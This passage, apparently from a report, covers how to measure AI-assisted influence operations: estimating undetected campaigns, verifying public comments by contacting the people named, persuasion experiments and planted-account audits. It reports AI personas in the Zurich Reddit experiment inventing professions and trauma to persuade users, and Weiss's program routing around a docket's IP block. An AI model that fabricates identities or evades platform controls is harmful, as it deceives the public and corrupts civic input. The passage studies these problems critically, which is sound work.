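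In general, let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the two investigators find a particular operation. If they work independently, the estimate tends towards

N × (average of p₁) × (average of p₂) / (average of p₁p₂)

where N is the true number. When the operations that are easy for one investigator are also easy for the other, the average of the product is larger than the product of the averages, and the estimate is too low.

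Investigators who watch different places produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If one mostly examines Facebook and the other X, they will have few discoveries in common even when together they have found nearly everything. An overlap of 12 instead of 24 would double the estimate to 200.

Tips between investigators lower the estimate again. Suppose the second investigator found 8 of the 24 shared operations only because the first one passed on information. Without those 8, the second list has 32 operations and the overlap is 16, so the estimate rises to 120. Tips are a serious problem for the 2026 reports because in two of the clearest overlaps, the second company was following the first one's lead. These are the Burke network, found by OpenAI and Meta, and the Kenyan operation, which Anthropic found after a warning from OpenAI.

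It is also unclear what counts as the same operation. Anthropic linked the Russian actor in the Central African Republic to Politology, an organisation that took over part of the Wagner Group's influence work. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI saw possible links between the Latin American operation it had identified and the same organisation. This may be a match if an analyst counts organisations, but not if the analyst counts campaigns. Each real match the analyst misses raises the estimate.

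With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between investigators, but adding lists cannot reveal operations that every investigator is certain to miss.

### Whether low reach means a small threat

Few of the operations in these reports reached a large audience. The reassuring interpretation is that AI has made influence operations cheaper but not much more successful. OpenAI observed that its two October cases closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI made some tasks easier. A successful operation should also be hard to miss, because a larger audience includes more journalists, researchers and opponents who might investigate it.

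The worrying interpretation of low reach in takedown reports is that investigators mostly catch careless operators, and that the successful ones are still at work. Low reach can also result from early discovery. Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, and nobody knows how many people they would have reached.

The Bandera affair weakens the assumption that success leads to exposure. The story reached the press in Peru and Poland and drew a response from a politician, but the link to Russian operators emerged from their ChatGPT reports, not from this publicity. This is only one case, and the operators' own mistakes did eventually expose them, but a more careful team might have had the same success and remained unknown. The reports are therefore decent evidence that crude operations rarely spread far, but poor evidence about skilled ones.

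To decide between the two interpretations, investigators need a list of operations that does not depend on platforms or AI companies having caught them. A contractor's leaked files or the evidence in a court case could provide one. Suppose such files named 20 operations, of which the companies had previously caught 8. The catch rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 64%. It would be even more important to compare the audiences of the 12 missed operations with those of the 8. Similarly small audiences would support the reassuring interpretation, while much larger ones would suggest that the companies miss the operations that matter most. Contractors whose files leak are probably careless in other ways too, so the catch rate for operators in general might be lower.

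Companies could publish, for every operation they find, when it began, when and how they found it, and how large its genuine audience was by then. If operations that lasted longer before discovery had much larger audiences, early removal would explain part of the low reach. An auditor could measure the catch rate more directly with planted accounts, whose origin is known from the start. None of this would show whether the campaigns changed opinions, which *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats as an open question.

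## Checking public comments by contacting the people named

Many comments in an official docket carry the name and email address of their supposed author, so an agency can ask that person whether they wrote the comment. Platforms rarely have this kind of evidence. The person's answer doesn't depend on how human the comment sounds, so better language models don't weaken this check.

This check works only when there is someone to contact. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, studied ten federal agencies in *Federal Rulemaking* (2021). GAO found that US law does not require commenters to identify themselves or agencies to verify their identities, and that all ten agencies accept anonymous comments. At eight of them, most comments had no email address.

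### What can be false about a comment

An operator can invent a person to sign a comment, or use a real person's name without consent. It is also possible that a real person holds the view and had a model write it down, which may be no wrong at all. A text detector cannot tell these cases apart, but the people named often can:

| Who is behind the comment | Result from a perfect text detector | Likely result of contacting the person named |
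|---|---|---|
| An invented person | A flag, but only if a model wrote the text | A bounced message or silence |
| A real person who never agreed to it | A flag, but only if a model wrote the text | A denial |
| A real person who used a model | A flag | A confirmation |

For example, the Technology Policy Institute's Pangram test of comments to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have given the same result whether or not the commenters existed.

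### The net neutrality docket of 2017

The largest known case followed the FCC's 2017 proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or favouring particular websites. The FCC received about 22 million comments. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* reports that New York's attorney general later found nearly 18 million were fake, though no modern language model was involved.

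About 8.5 million of the fake comments used the names of real people. Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign in support of repeal. Its contractors were supposed to recruit commenters with prizes such as gift cards, but instead submitted comments in consumers' names without asking them. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud. A 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules under invented names. Another 1.6 million comments in favour of the rules also had fake names, and investigators never found their source.

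Repetition exposed much of this. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes a campaign of 1.3 million comments in which software built each sentence from interchangeable phrases. A sentence with three options in each of eight places has 3⁸, or 6,561, versions, but they all share a structure that an analyst can recover. Twenty campaigns of duplicated comments accounted for 17 million of the 22 million comments. The timing was also suspicious. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second, according to a Pew analysis that Radio World reported.

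Duplicate comments alone do not prove fraud, because real supporters also send form letters. Two teams therefore contacted the people named, according to Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said*. The Wall Street Journal asked 2,757 people whether they had posted the comments under their names, and 72% said no. In a larger survey by the Startup Policy Lab, 88% of respondents named on comments for repeal denied writing them, compared with 4% of those named on comments for keeping the rules.

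The 4% figure is misleading. The attorney general later found 9.3 million fake comments on that side, but messages to invented people bounced, so the percentage excluded them. The comments for repeal used the addresses of real people, who could reply and deny submitting them. A contact survey therefore has to report bounced messages as well as denials, although some messages bounce because an address was mistyped or an account was closed.

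Attempts to filter out fake comments using only the data gave opposite results. Next TV's *BFA Study* describes an analysis for Broadband for America that removed 7.75 million comments with fictitious email domains and 1.72 million from abroad. Of the rest, 69.9% supported repealing the net neutrality rules. But this filter removed comments from invented people while keeping those filed under stolen names. If it kept all 8.5 million comments from the coalition's own contractors, they made up about two-thirds of the remainder. A Stanford researcher kept only the roughly 800,000 unique comments and found that 99.7% favoured net neutrality, according to PC Gamer's *Almost everyone who sent the FCC a unique comment last year*. That filter also discarded comments from everyone who had willingly signed a form letter.

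### When the wording no longer repeats

In October 2019 Weiss tested fake comments that did not repeat one another on a federal docket about Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Weiss further trained a small version of GPT-2 on comments from similar dockets, picked 1,001 coherent comments out of about 2,000, and had a program submit them over four days. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments the docket received. The site apparently blocked the program's network address after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through other addresses. Weiss also asked 108 people to sort a sample of the comments into human and machine-written, and they were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. Weiss withdrew the comments after the docket closed.

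The program in the experiment only had to fill in a text box, so an agency that grew suspicious would have had no name or address to check, and better detectors don't solve that problem. The experiment is otherwise mainly of historical interest, because it tested human readers and the best detectors have improved enormously since then.

In 2023, the US tax agency, the IRS, received 44,821 comments on a proposed rule about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, and some commenters said that AI had helped them write. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) warns that AI can write a slightly different comment for each person, which makes near-duplicates harder to find. IRS officials told GAO that they had no way to identify AI-assisted comments. They also said that the number of comments did not substantially delay the rule, because they had enough staff at the time. The IRS had no procedures for mass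 or AI-assisted comments, and GAO recommended that it adopt some.

These commenters may well have been real people with real views. Other people complained in the same docket that AI-written submissions were "spamming" the agency and drowning out their own concerns. Contacting a sample of the commenters could have shown whether the problem was impersonation or only volume.

### The South Coast check

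The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against two rules that would have added fees to new gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most agenda items attract only a few comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

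That headline goes further than the evidence, since the article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has denied using AI in this campaign, though the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. The executive had earlier said that CiviClick approached more than half a million people in the region. If so, only about 4% of them would have had to respond to produce 20,000 genuine emails.

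Staff found some of the emails disturbing. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, and several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address. Neither oddity shows whether the people named sent the emails. An advocacy platform might send all its users' letters from one address. Letters in the files of South Coast AQMD (2025) also share the same opening under different names, but form letters normally do, and nobody has shown that these letters came from CiviClick.

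The agency then contacted 172 of the people named. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, three said they knew nothing about it, and 167 did not answer. Five replies are too few to estimate precisely what share of the letters were false. Three of the five (60%) were denials, but even if the five were a random sample of all the people named, the 95% confidence interval would run from 15% to 95%. The sample was probably not random, because people chose whether to reply.

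Without assumptions about the people who stayed silent, the check supports only a very wide range. If all 167 had written their letters, the false share among those contacted is 3/172, or 1.7%. If none had, it is 170/172, or 98.8%. More generally, let r be the fraction who reply and d the fraction of replies that are denials. The false share F then satisfies

rd ≤ F ≤ rd + (1 − r)

so the range is always as wide as the fraction who did not reply. In this case that was 97%.

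The agency cannot tell from silence whether a comment was genuine. A genuine writer might have lost interest. Someone whose name was stolen might be angry enough to answer, or might mistake a message about an unfamiliar letter for spam. An invented person cannot reply unless the operator controls the address. The agency was therefore right to call its results inconclusive.

If staff chose the 172 at random and the three denials were truthful, at least about 90 of the 20,000 letters were false, with 95% confidence. In a similar dispute over air rules in the San Francisco Bay Area, reporters found at least ten people who had not agreed to letters in their names, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. Those denials are evidence of impersonation, but they do not show how common it was.

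### What a useful check would require

The response rate matters far more than the number of people contacted. Suppose that 60% of those who reply deny writing, as in the South Coast check. The range for the false share among the people contacted would then depend on the response rate as follows:

| Response rate | Lowest possible false share | Highest possible false share |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 99% |
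| 30% | 18% | 88% |
| 60% | 36% | 76% |
| 80% | 48% | 68% |
| 90% | 54% | 64% |

Contacting all 20,000 people would not have helped South Coast if only 3% had replied. A random sample of 400 with an 80% response rate would have given a range of 48% to 68%, plus about 5 percentage points at each end for sampling error. That is narrow enough to distinguish a campaign with a few bad signatures from one that was mostly forged.

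Reaching 80% would take repeated emails, phone calls, letters and perhaps visits. An agency can save effort by pursuing only a random sample of the people who didn't reply. Suppose South Coast had picked 50 of its 167 non-repliers at random and followed up persistently. If 45 eventually answered and 9 of those denied writing, then between 9 and 14 of the 50 letters would be false, or 18–28%. Adding the original replies gives a rough estimate of 19–29% for all 172, with a sampling error of about 10 points at each end, whereas the original replies alone gave no useful estimate.

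Staff should look up contact details independently where they can, for instance in voter records, because someone who forges a comment can supply an email address they control and confirm the comment from it. Staff should ask soon and quote the comment, since people forget what they signed. Some people will still deny comments they did write. The agency could estimate how many by contacting people who submitted a comment and also spoke at a hearing. If 5% of these people deny their comments, a 5% denial rate among everyone else is not evidence of forgery.

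GAO's survey of commenters at ten agencies is the most careful published attempt. According to Bloomberg Government's *Are You Real?*, GAO sent about 10,000 randomly selected people two questions about comments on rules from 2013 to 2017. Depending on the agency, 48–87% confirmed their comments and 5–30% denied them. At the agency where only 48% confirmed, at least 22% did neither, perhaps because they could not remember. FedScoop notes that the denial rates describe only people who replied, and the stated margin of error of at most 9 points does not account for any difference between them and people who didn't reply. The rates also exclude comments without an email address, which were the majority at most of these agencies.

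Some authorities have instead waited for victims to come to them. During the net neutrality dispute, New York's attorney general set up a website where people could check whether comments used their names (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2017). This can find victims and witnesses for a prosecution, but it gives only a minimum count of victims because most people never think to check.

### When a weak check is enough

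Some questions can be answered without an accurate estimate of the false share. In February 2026 Washington State's legislature considered a 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million. People can register for or against a bill on the legislature's website by giving a name, an address and contact information. The Spokesman-Review found no apparent check that these details are true, and reported that Republican lawmakers often cited the total against the tax bill as evidence that the bill was unpopular.

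Then people began to find their own names on the list. According to GeekWire, the site listed one of the bill's Senate co-sponsors as an opponent twice. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* reports that nearly 200 people contacted lawmakers about false sign-ins. In a statement from Washington House Democrats (2026), the finance committee's chair said there might be tens of thousands of fraudulent or duplicate entries. Fraud and duplication are different problems, however. Invest in Washington Now, a group that supports the tax, counted 22,251 duplicates for the House hearing but acknowledged that some might be different people with common names.

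Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, describes the campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. A simple script could also have submitted the names if it had a way past the site's bot test. A text detector would be little use in either case, because a sign-in need not contain prose.

Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026) analysed 123,289 sign-ins and found odd patterns on both sides. For example, 807 names in favour of the tax appeared only during the same five hours of one night. After removing names that appeared only at night, it counted 90,408 opponents and 9,112 supporters, and concluded that fraud had not created the majority. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the filter keeps any false name entered during the day.

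Contacting people could settle that question even if few responded. For the opponents to lose their majority, about 90% of their names would have to be false. Suppose the legislature contacted 200 of them at random and only 40 confirmed. Even if all the other names were false, the legislature could be 95% confident that at least about 15% of the opponents, or more than 13,000 people, were genuine. That is more than the number of supporters, even if all of them are real. The 40 confirmations could therefore be enough to show that the majority was real, but the amount of fraud would remain almost unknown.

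### Whether agencies should count comments at all

One answer is that agencies should ignore the number of comments, since US law does not require them to consider it, as Marcum and Paine note. On this view, a forged signature wrongs the person named but barely affects the rule, because a sound argument is still sound if a model wrote it. IRS officials similarly say they must consider every unique comment, whether or not AI wrote it.

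An agency can weigh an argument without knowing who wrote it, but if it relies on a personal account, it matters whether the person exists and the story is true. One of Weiss's generated comments claimed to be from someone who had been a social worker in Idaho for over 35 years, and another from a diabetic parent worried about losing insurance. Agencies could contact only the people whose testimony they plan to rely on. That would be a short list, and they wouldn't need to contact the thousands of others.

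Even if an agency ignores the number of comments, its staff still have to read them. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, suggests that agencies consider posting one example of a set of identical comments. But when a model words each letter differently, staff have to group comments by argument, which takes more judgement than matching text.

Elected boards and legislatures, by contrast, have good reason to care how many people support a proposal. The consultant behind the South Coast campaign said its emails made "a massive difference", though he had an interest in saying so. Nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board of a legal challenge, so the vote doesn't show what effect the emails had.

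But a count of comments is a poor measure of public opinion even when every comment is genuine. South Coast's 20,000 emails would represent about 0.1% of the region's residents, largely those a paid campaign reached. In Washington, about 90% of sign-ins opposed the tax, while Invest in Washington Now cites polls showing more than 60% support. South Coast is considering a system to verify that a human sent each comment, according to Planning Magazine. That could make forgery harder, but the comments would still come from people who cared most or were mobilised by a campaign. A board that wants to know what residents think should survey a random sample of them and use the comments to find arguments and facts it has missed.

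## Measuring influence on opinion

An agency that reached every commenter, or a platform that found every persona, would still not know whether the false voices had changed anybody's mind. Influence is a causal effect: the difference between what people think or do after a campaign and what the same people would have thought or done without it. For one person,

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

where Y is an outcome, such as support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and 1 and 0 stand for seeing and not seeing the campaign. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers compare groups. If chance alone decided who saw the campaign, the groups should otherwise be alike, and the difference between their averages estimates the average effect.

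Suppose an operator's personas attack a town's plan for a road toll. The posts can influence residents only if residents see them, which is called *exposure*. Residents who see them may change their *belief* about the toll, their *impression of what people think* (concluding, for example, that most of the town is against it), or a *decision*, such as how to vote or whether to speak at the hearing. Any of these can change without the others. A resident who still supports the toll may stay at home because she now thinks she is alone, and a survey of views on the toll alone would miss this. Researchers would also have to ask residents what share of the town they think opposes the toll, and compare the answers with the true share.

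A list of machine accounts or a count of their followers does not measure their influence on opinion. Researchers could measure influence without identifying any machine accounts. For example, if a platform hid all replies about a toll from a random half of residents, a survey of both halves would show the effect of the whole discussion, whoever wrote it. Separating the machine accounts' contribution from that of human residents would take further evidence.

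### Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter

The best-known attempt to measure a real campaign's influence is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), the source of Schroeder and colleagues' remark that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content. The study surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. It also collected 1.2 billion posts from all the accounts these users followed and looked for accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign states.

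Ten percent of the respondents accounted for 98% of the exposures to Russian posts. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, along with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the operation mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

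The researchers then tested whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views more. They found no meaningful relationship with positions on eight issues, with how far apart people thought the candidates were, or with voting. In their model, the estimated effect on the vote was 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

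Even the upper end of that interval, 0.78 points among Twitter users, is small. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so it equals about 0.16 points among all adults. If those people all switched from Clinton to Trump, the gap between the candidates would change by about 0.3 points. The study is good evidence against a large direct effect, though a shift of that size could decide an exceptionally close state.

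The study did not randomly assign people to see the posts. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes stable differences between them, but not differences in how their views were already changing. The researchers knew which posts could have appeared in a feed but not which ones people read, and this kind of error tends to bias estimates towards zero. One percent of the sample is only 15 people. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters if they had reached them.

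Schroeder and colleagues describe the study as finding no effect on turnout, but its main models combined staying at home and voting for another candidate into a single outcome. The study also left out other platforms and the hacking of political opponents. Eady and colleagues suggest that the operation may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which would damage trust in elections. Comparing more and less exposed Twitter users cannot detect that effect, because news coverage of the operation reached both groups.

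### The Zurich experiment

The secret test on r/ChangeMyView had an advantage over the Twitter study because the researchers controlled the posts. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's interim summary, reports that they randomly assigned each new post on the forum to one of three kinds of reply. In the generic condition, the model received only the post. In the personalised condition, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as inferred by another model from their history. In the third, the reply came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, the system generated 16 candidates, a model selected one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after at least ten minutes.

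| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Fine-tuned on the forum | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

Only the comparison among the three machine conditions was randomised. It showed no clear gain from using personal information and a loss from imitating the forum's style. The comparison with people, which drew most of the attention, is weaker. The human figure covers ordinary comments by whoever chose to reply, including careless ones, whereas each machine reply was the best of 16. The team also dropped 583 of its 1,061 posts because somebody later deleted them. If none of those would have produced a delta, and deletions were equally common in each condition, the personalised rate would fall from 18% to about 8%, still well above the human rate of 3%.

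The study also had no condition in which the accounts stayed silent, so some posters who gave them a delta might have changed their minds anyway because of another comment. A delta records what the poster says in public at the time, and the thousands of people who only read the thread leave no such record.

The replies also combined arguments with false life stories. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments the moderators released. In 43% of them, the account claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and 65% appealed to personal experience. The release does not show which condition each comment belonged to, so nobody outside the team can test whether the invented experiences were what persuaded people.

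The posters had not agreed to take part and learned of the test only after it ended. The researchers argued that the importance of the question justified breaking the forum's rules. Critics replied that this was not the researchers' decision to make. The Decoder reports that the model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Reddit's chief legal officer called the test "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

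The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025). The committee later gave the project's leader a formal warning but judged the risks to have been minimal, and the university stood by its approval. It also promised stricter reviews and said the team would not publish its results. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, calls the experiment unethical but defends field experiments that researchers conduct openly. Researchers could, for example, recruit people for a forum, tell them at the start that some participants may be machines, and reveal which ones only at the end.

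### Persuasion in controlled conversations

Experiments with consenting participants give much firmer estimates of how persuasive a model can be. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further than a 200-word message from the same model, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%. Estimates from conversations therefore overstate the effect of a persona's post on someone who only scrolls past it. Giving the model information about the participant increased the effect by less than half a percentage point on average, which fits the Zurich result.

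In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models with world-class competitive debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more.

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A persona that has to pass as human in a live chat faces the same limits. They matter less on a forum, where a long comment that appears after ten minutes surprises nobody. The median comment in the Zurich archive had 226 words.

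When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A single conversation shortly before a vote could therefore matter more than the 1.9-point figure suggests, and a persona that stays in a community for a year can repeat its arguments.

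Changing a belief is also different from changing a decision. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge people to sign real petitions, which required giving a name and an email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, signing rose by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the models and prompts that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects across the first experiment's 15 conditions was 0.05. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An operator could fill a petition or a docket this way without changing any beliefs, so an opinion poll would not detect the effect.

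All these participants had agreed to a conversation, usually for pay. Those in the experiment reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris still moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

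In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot told some people that it was human and others that it was an AI, and it was equally persuasive either way. If that holds on social media, hiding that the writer is a machine does little to make its arguments more persuasive. Any extra influence from a secret operation would have to come from inventing experiences, reaching people who would not choose to talk with a chatbot, or looking like many people at once.

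### The effect of seeming to be a crowd

There is less evidence about the last of these, although Schroeder and colleagues stress this harm most. *Is Two Better than One?* (2019) describes an older experiment in which three good arguments persuaded people more when they came from three people than from one. Three weak arguments persuaded people less when they came from three people. Splitting a case among several personas could therefore help an operator who has good arguments and hurt one who has weak ones. Testing this in a live debate would require varying the number of apparent speakers while keeping the arguments the same.

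Researchers have mostly studied larger crowds in simulation. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) set up discussions among 200 agents that imitated Reddit users, then added 80 agents that argued against the majority. The share of simulated users who openly opposed the majority view rose by 33.2 percentage points on capitalism, 12.5 on abortion and 0.5 on feminism.

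These figures come from simulations in which language models play people, so no human changed an opinion. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. In one test, adding 20 agents among 200 had no detectable effect, while in another, a single agent among 50 raised the opposing share from 10.4% to 42.9% when everyone could see its posts. Such simulations can help researchers choose which conditions to test on people, but they cannot measure how far a real public would move.

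### Why small effects need enormous samples

Suppose researchers compare two groups of voters, one of which a campaign could reach. They want an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in the share who support a candidate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If about half of all voters support the candidate, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / d² ≈ 3.92/d²

people. For a difference of one percentage point, d is 0.01 and n is about 39,000.

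Real campaigns reach only some of the voters, which dilutes the effect. If 1% of voters see a campaign and each of them becomes two points likelier to change sides, the overall shift is 0.02 points. The table keeps the effect on each exposed voter at two points and varies the share exposed:

| Voters exposed | Overall shift | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 points | 9,800 |
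| 50% | 1 point | 39,000 |
| 10% | 0.2 points | 980,000 |
| 1% | 0.02 points | 98 million |

A survey would need two groups of 98 million people to detect an effect of 0.02 percentage points. That is about 80% of the 245 million adults in the United States in 2016. An effect too small for any survey to find could still decide a close election. Among five million voters, 0.02 points is 1,000 people, and if they all switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 2,000 votes.

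The first and last rows describe the same effect on each exposed person. If researchers know whom the campaign would reach, they can study only those people and need 9,800 in each group instead of 98 million.

The interpretation of a result also depends on how many people the message could have reached. Economists often report a *persuasion rate*, which is the share of exposed people who did what the message asked, among those who would not have done it anyway. They calculate it by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in exposure. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric and donations, uses the same data to estimate a rate of 0.94% if the message could have reached everybody and about 9.45% if it could have reached a tenth of them.

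### Problems that a larger sample does not solve

A national campaign may leave no unexposed group. People who never saw its posts can still hear the message from friends, journalists or politicians who repeat it. In 2016, most exposures to Russian posts came through retweets by ordinary accounts. If the message spreads from the exposed group to the comparison group, opinions shift in both, and the difference between them understates the campaign's total effect.

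Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing whole communities instead of individuals, but members of a community resemble one another, so each additional member provides less information. With communities of 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.01 between members' answers, a study needs about 11 times as many people, or about 430,000 in each group instead of 39,000.

Operators also choose when to post and whom to target. If personas attack a minister on the day a scandal breaks, the minister's ratings will fall whether or not anyone reads the posts, so comparing ratings before and after the attack would attribute the scandal's effect to the personas. If the operator targets voters who are already turning against the minister, support will fall more among people exposed to the posts than among others, even if the posts have no effect.

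### Designs that could measure it

Randomly changing people's feeds avoids most of these problems. A platform that has found a network of personas could hide the network's posts from a random half of users and record, in both halves, each time the feed would have shown one. Comparing only the users whose feeds would have shown at least one of these posts gives the efficient comparison in the first row of the table. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two political experiments that platforms have already run. In one, Facebook tested whether seeing that friends had voted led people to vote. In the other, changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds reduced exposure to like-minded sources without reducing polarisation.

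The objection is that the platform would knowingly leave half its users exposed to a deception. *Staggered removal* limits this harm. A platform that cannot hide an operation everywhere at once could randomly choose which communities to clear first, then compare opinion there with opinion in communities still waiting. If the wait is only a few days, the comparison will miss effects that build up slowly and those that people carry over from before the removal. Both designs cover only operations that somebody has found.

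Researchers could set up a standing panel before anyone discovers an operation, with members who regularly answer surveys and share records of what their feeds displayed. Once a platform published the operation's accounts, researchers could check which members had been exposed to them. If an operation reached 1% of a 100,000-member panel, comparing the 1,000 exposed members with the rest could detect a difference as small as about 4.5 points. If members' earlier answers predict their later ones with a correlation of 0.9, adjusting for them lowers this threshold to about 1.9 points. The panel in the 2016 study was about a seventieth of that size. A larger panel would still have to account for nonrandom exposure, and it would depend on platforms sharing records of what they displayed.

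### Whether the danger is exaggerated

Sceptics emphasise how many people a message reaches. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Language models make text cheaper to produce, but they do not increase the total attention available. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48–74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that campaigns would find it much harder to get large numbers of voters to talk with a chatbot.

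Those who take the danger more seriously answer that the evidence comes from weaker tools than those now available. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. By March 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* had reported that seven newer models were more persuasive than such advertisements. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the cost and speed of human staff limited the Russian operation of 2016. AI personas could spend months in a community, test which messages succeed, and create the appearance of agreement. They can also post where an audience already exists. Users of r/ChangeMyView had asked for replies, so reaching them cost almost nothing.

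The evidence favours the sceptics on posts scattered across a large platform. Most people never see them, those who do are often already convinced, and a single message has a modest effect that fades. This evidence does not cover personas that hold long conversations or make a small community misjudge its own opinion. Nobody has measured the effect of either tactic in a real debate with an adequate comparison group. A campaign can also reach people most easily in a town meeting or a forum with a few hundred regulars, so it could matter there even if it had no visible effect on a national election.

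Overstating the danger can also do harm, because people who believe that machines decide elections may reject results that no machine affected. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may want to be caught, because an exposed operation can spread as much confusion as a successful one.

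## Audits with planted accounts, random samples and platform data

A platform knows how many fake accounts it has removed, but not how many it has missed. An auditor can estimate that number by creating accounts of known origin, called *planted accounts*, and recording how many the platform removes. The auditor can instead draw a random sample of existing accounts and investigate each one thoroughly, or work from the platform's own records.

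### From a removal rate to a total

Suppose an auditor plants 200 accounts and the platform removes 60 of them. The removal rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24–36%. If the platform removed 10,000 other fake accounts in the same period and caught them at the same rate, then about 33,000 existed and 23,000 are still active. Accounting for sampling error alone, the 95% interval for the total is about 28,000 to 42,000.

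This is capture–recapture with the auditor's own accounts as the marked fish. In general,

N = qR/p

where R is the number of accounts the platform removed, q is the share of those that really were fake, and p is the removal rate for planted accounts. If a tenth of the 10,000 belonged to real people, the estimate falls to 30,000. A platform could also raise p by banning accounts carelessly, so the auditor should follow a group of ordinary users, with their consent, and count how many of them lose their accounts by mistake.

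The calculation depends on the planted accounts resembling the real ones. Suppose half of the 200 planted accounts were crude and half were careful, and the platform removed 55 of the crude ones and 5 of the careful ones. The overall removal rate is still 30%. But if 8,000 of the 10,000 real accounts removed were crude and 2,000 were careful, the estimate becomes about 14,500 crude accounts and 40,000 careful ones. That makes a total of about 55,000 instead of 33,000. The estimate for careful accounts is also very uncertain because it is based on only 5 removals out of 100, and the true number could be anywhere from 18,000 to 120,000.

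Measuring a removal rate of 5% to within a fifth of its value takes about 1,800 planted accounts, compared with about 220 for a rate of 30%. An audit therefore needs the most planted accounts when it studies the kinds of account that platforms remove least often, which are also the most important to measure.

It is also hard to check how closely planted accounts resemble real accounts run by language models. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) notes that there is no public dataset of confirmed, manually labelled accounts of this kind. The Fox8-23 accounts come close, but their operators were careless enough to let them post a chatbot's refusals. An operator can make the audit's estimate unreliable by running accounts more carefully than the auditor ran the planted ones.

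### What bought engagement shows

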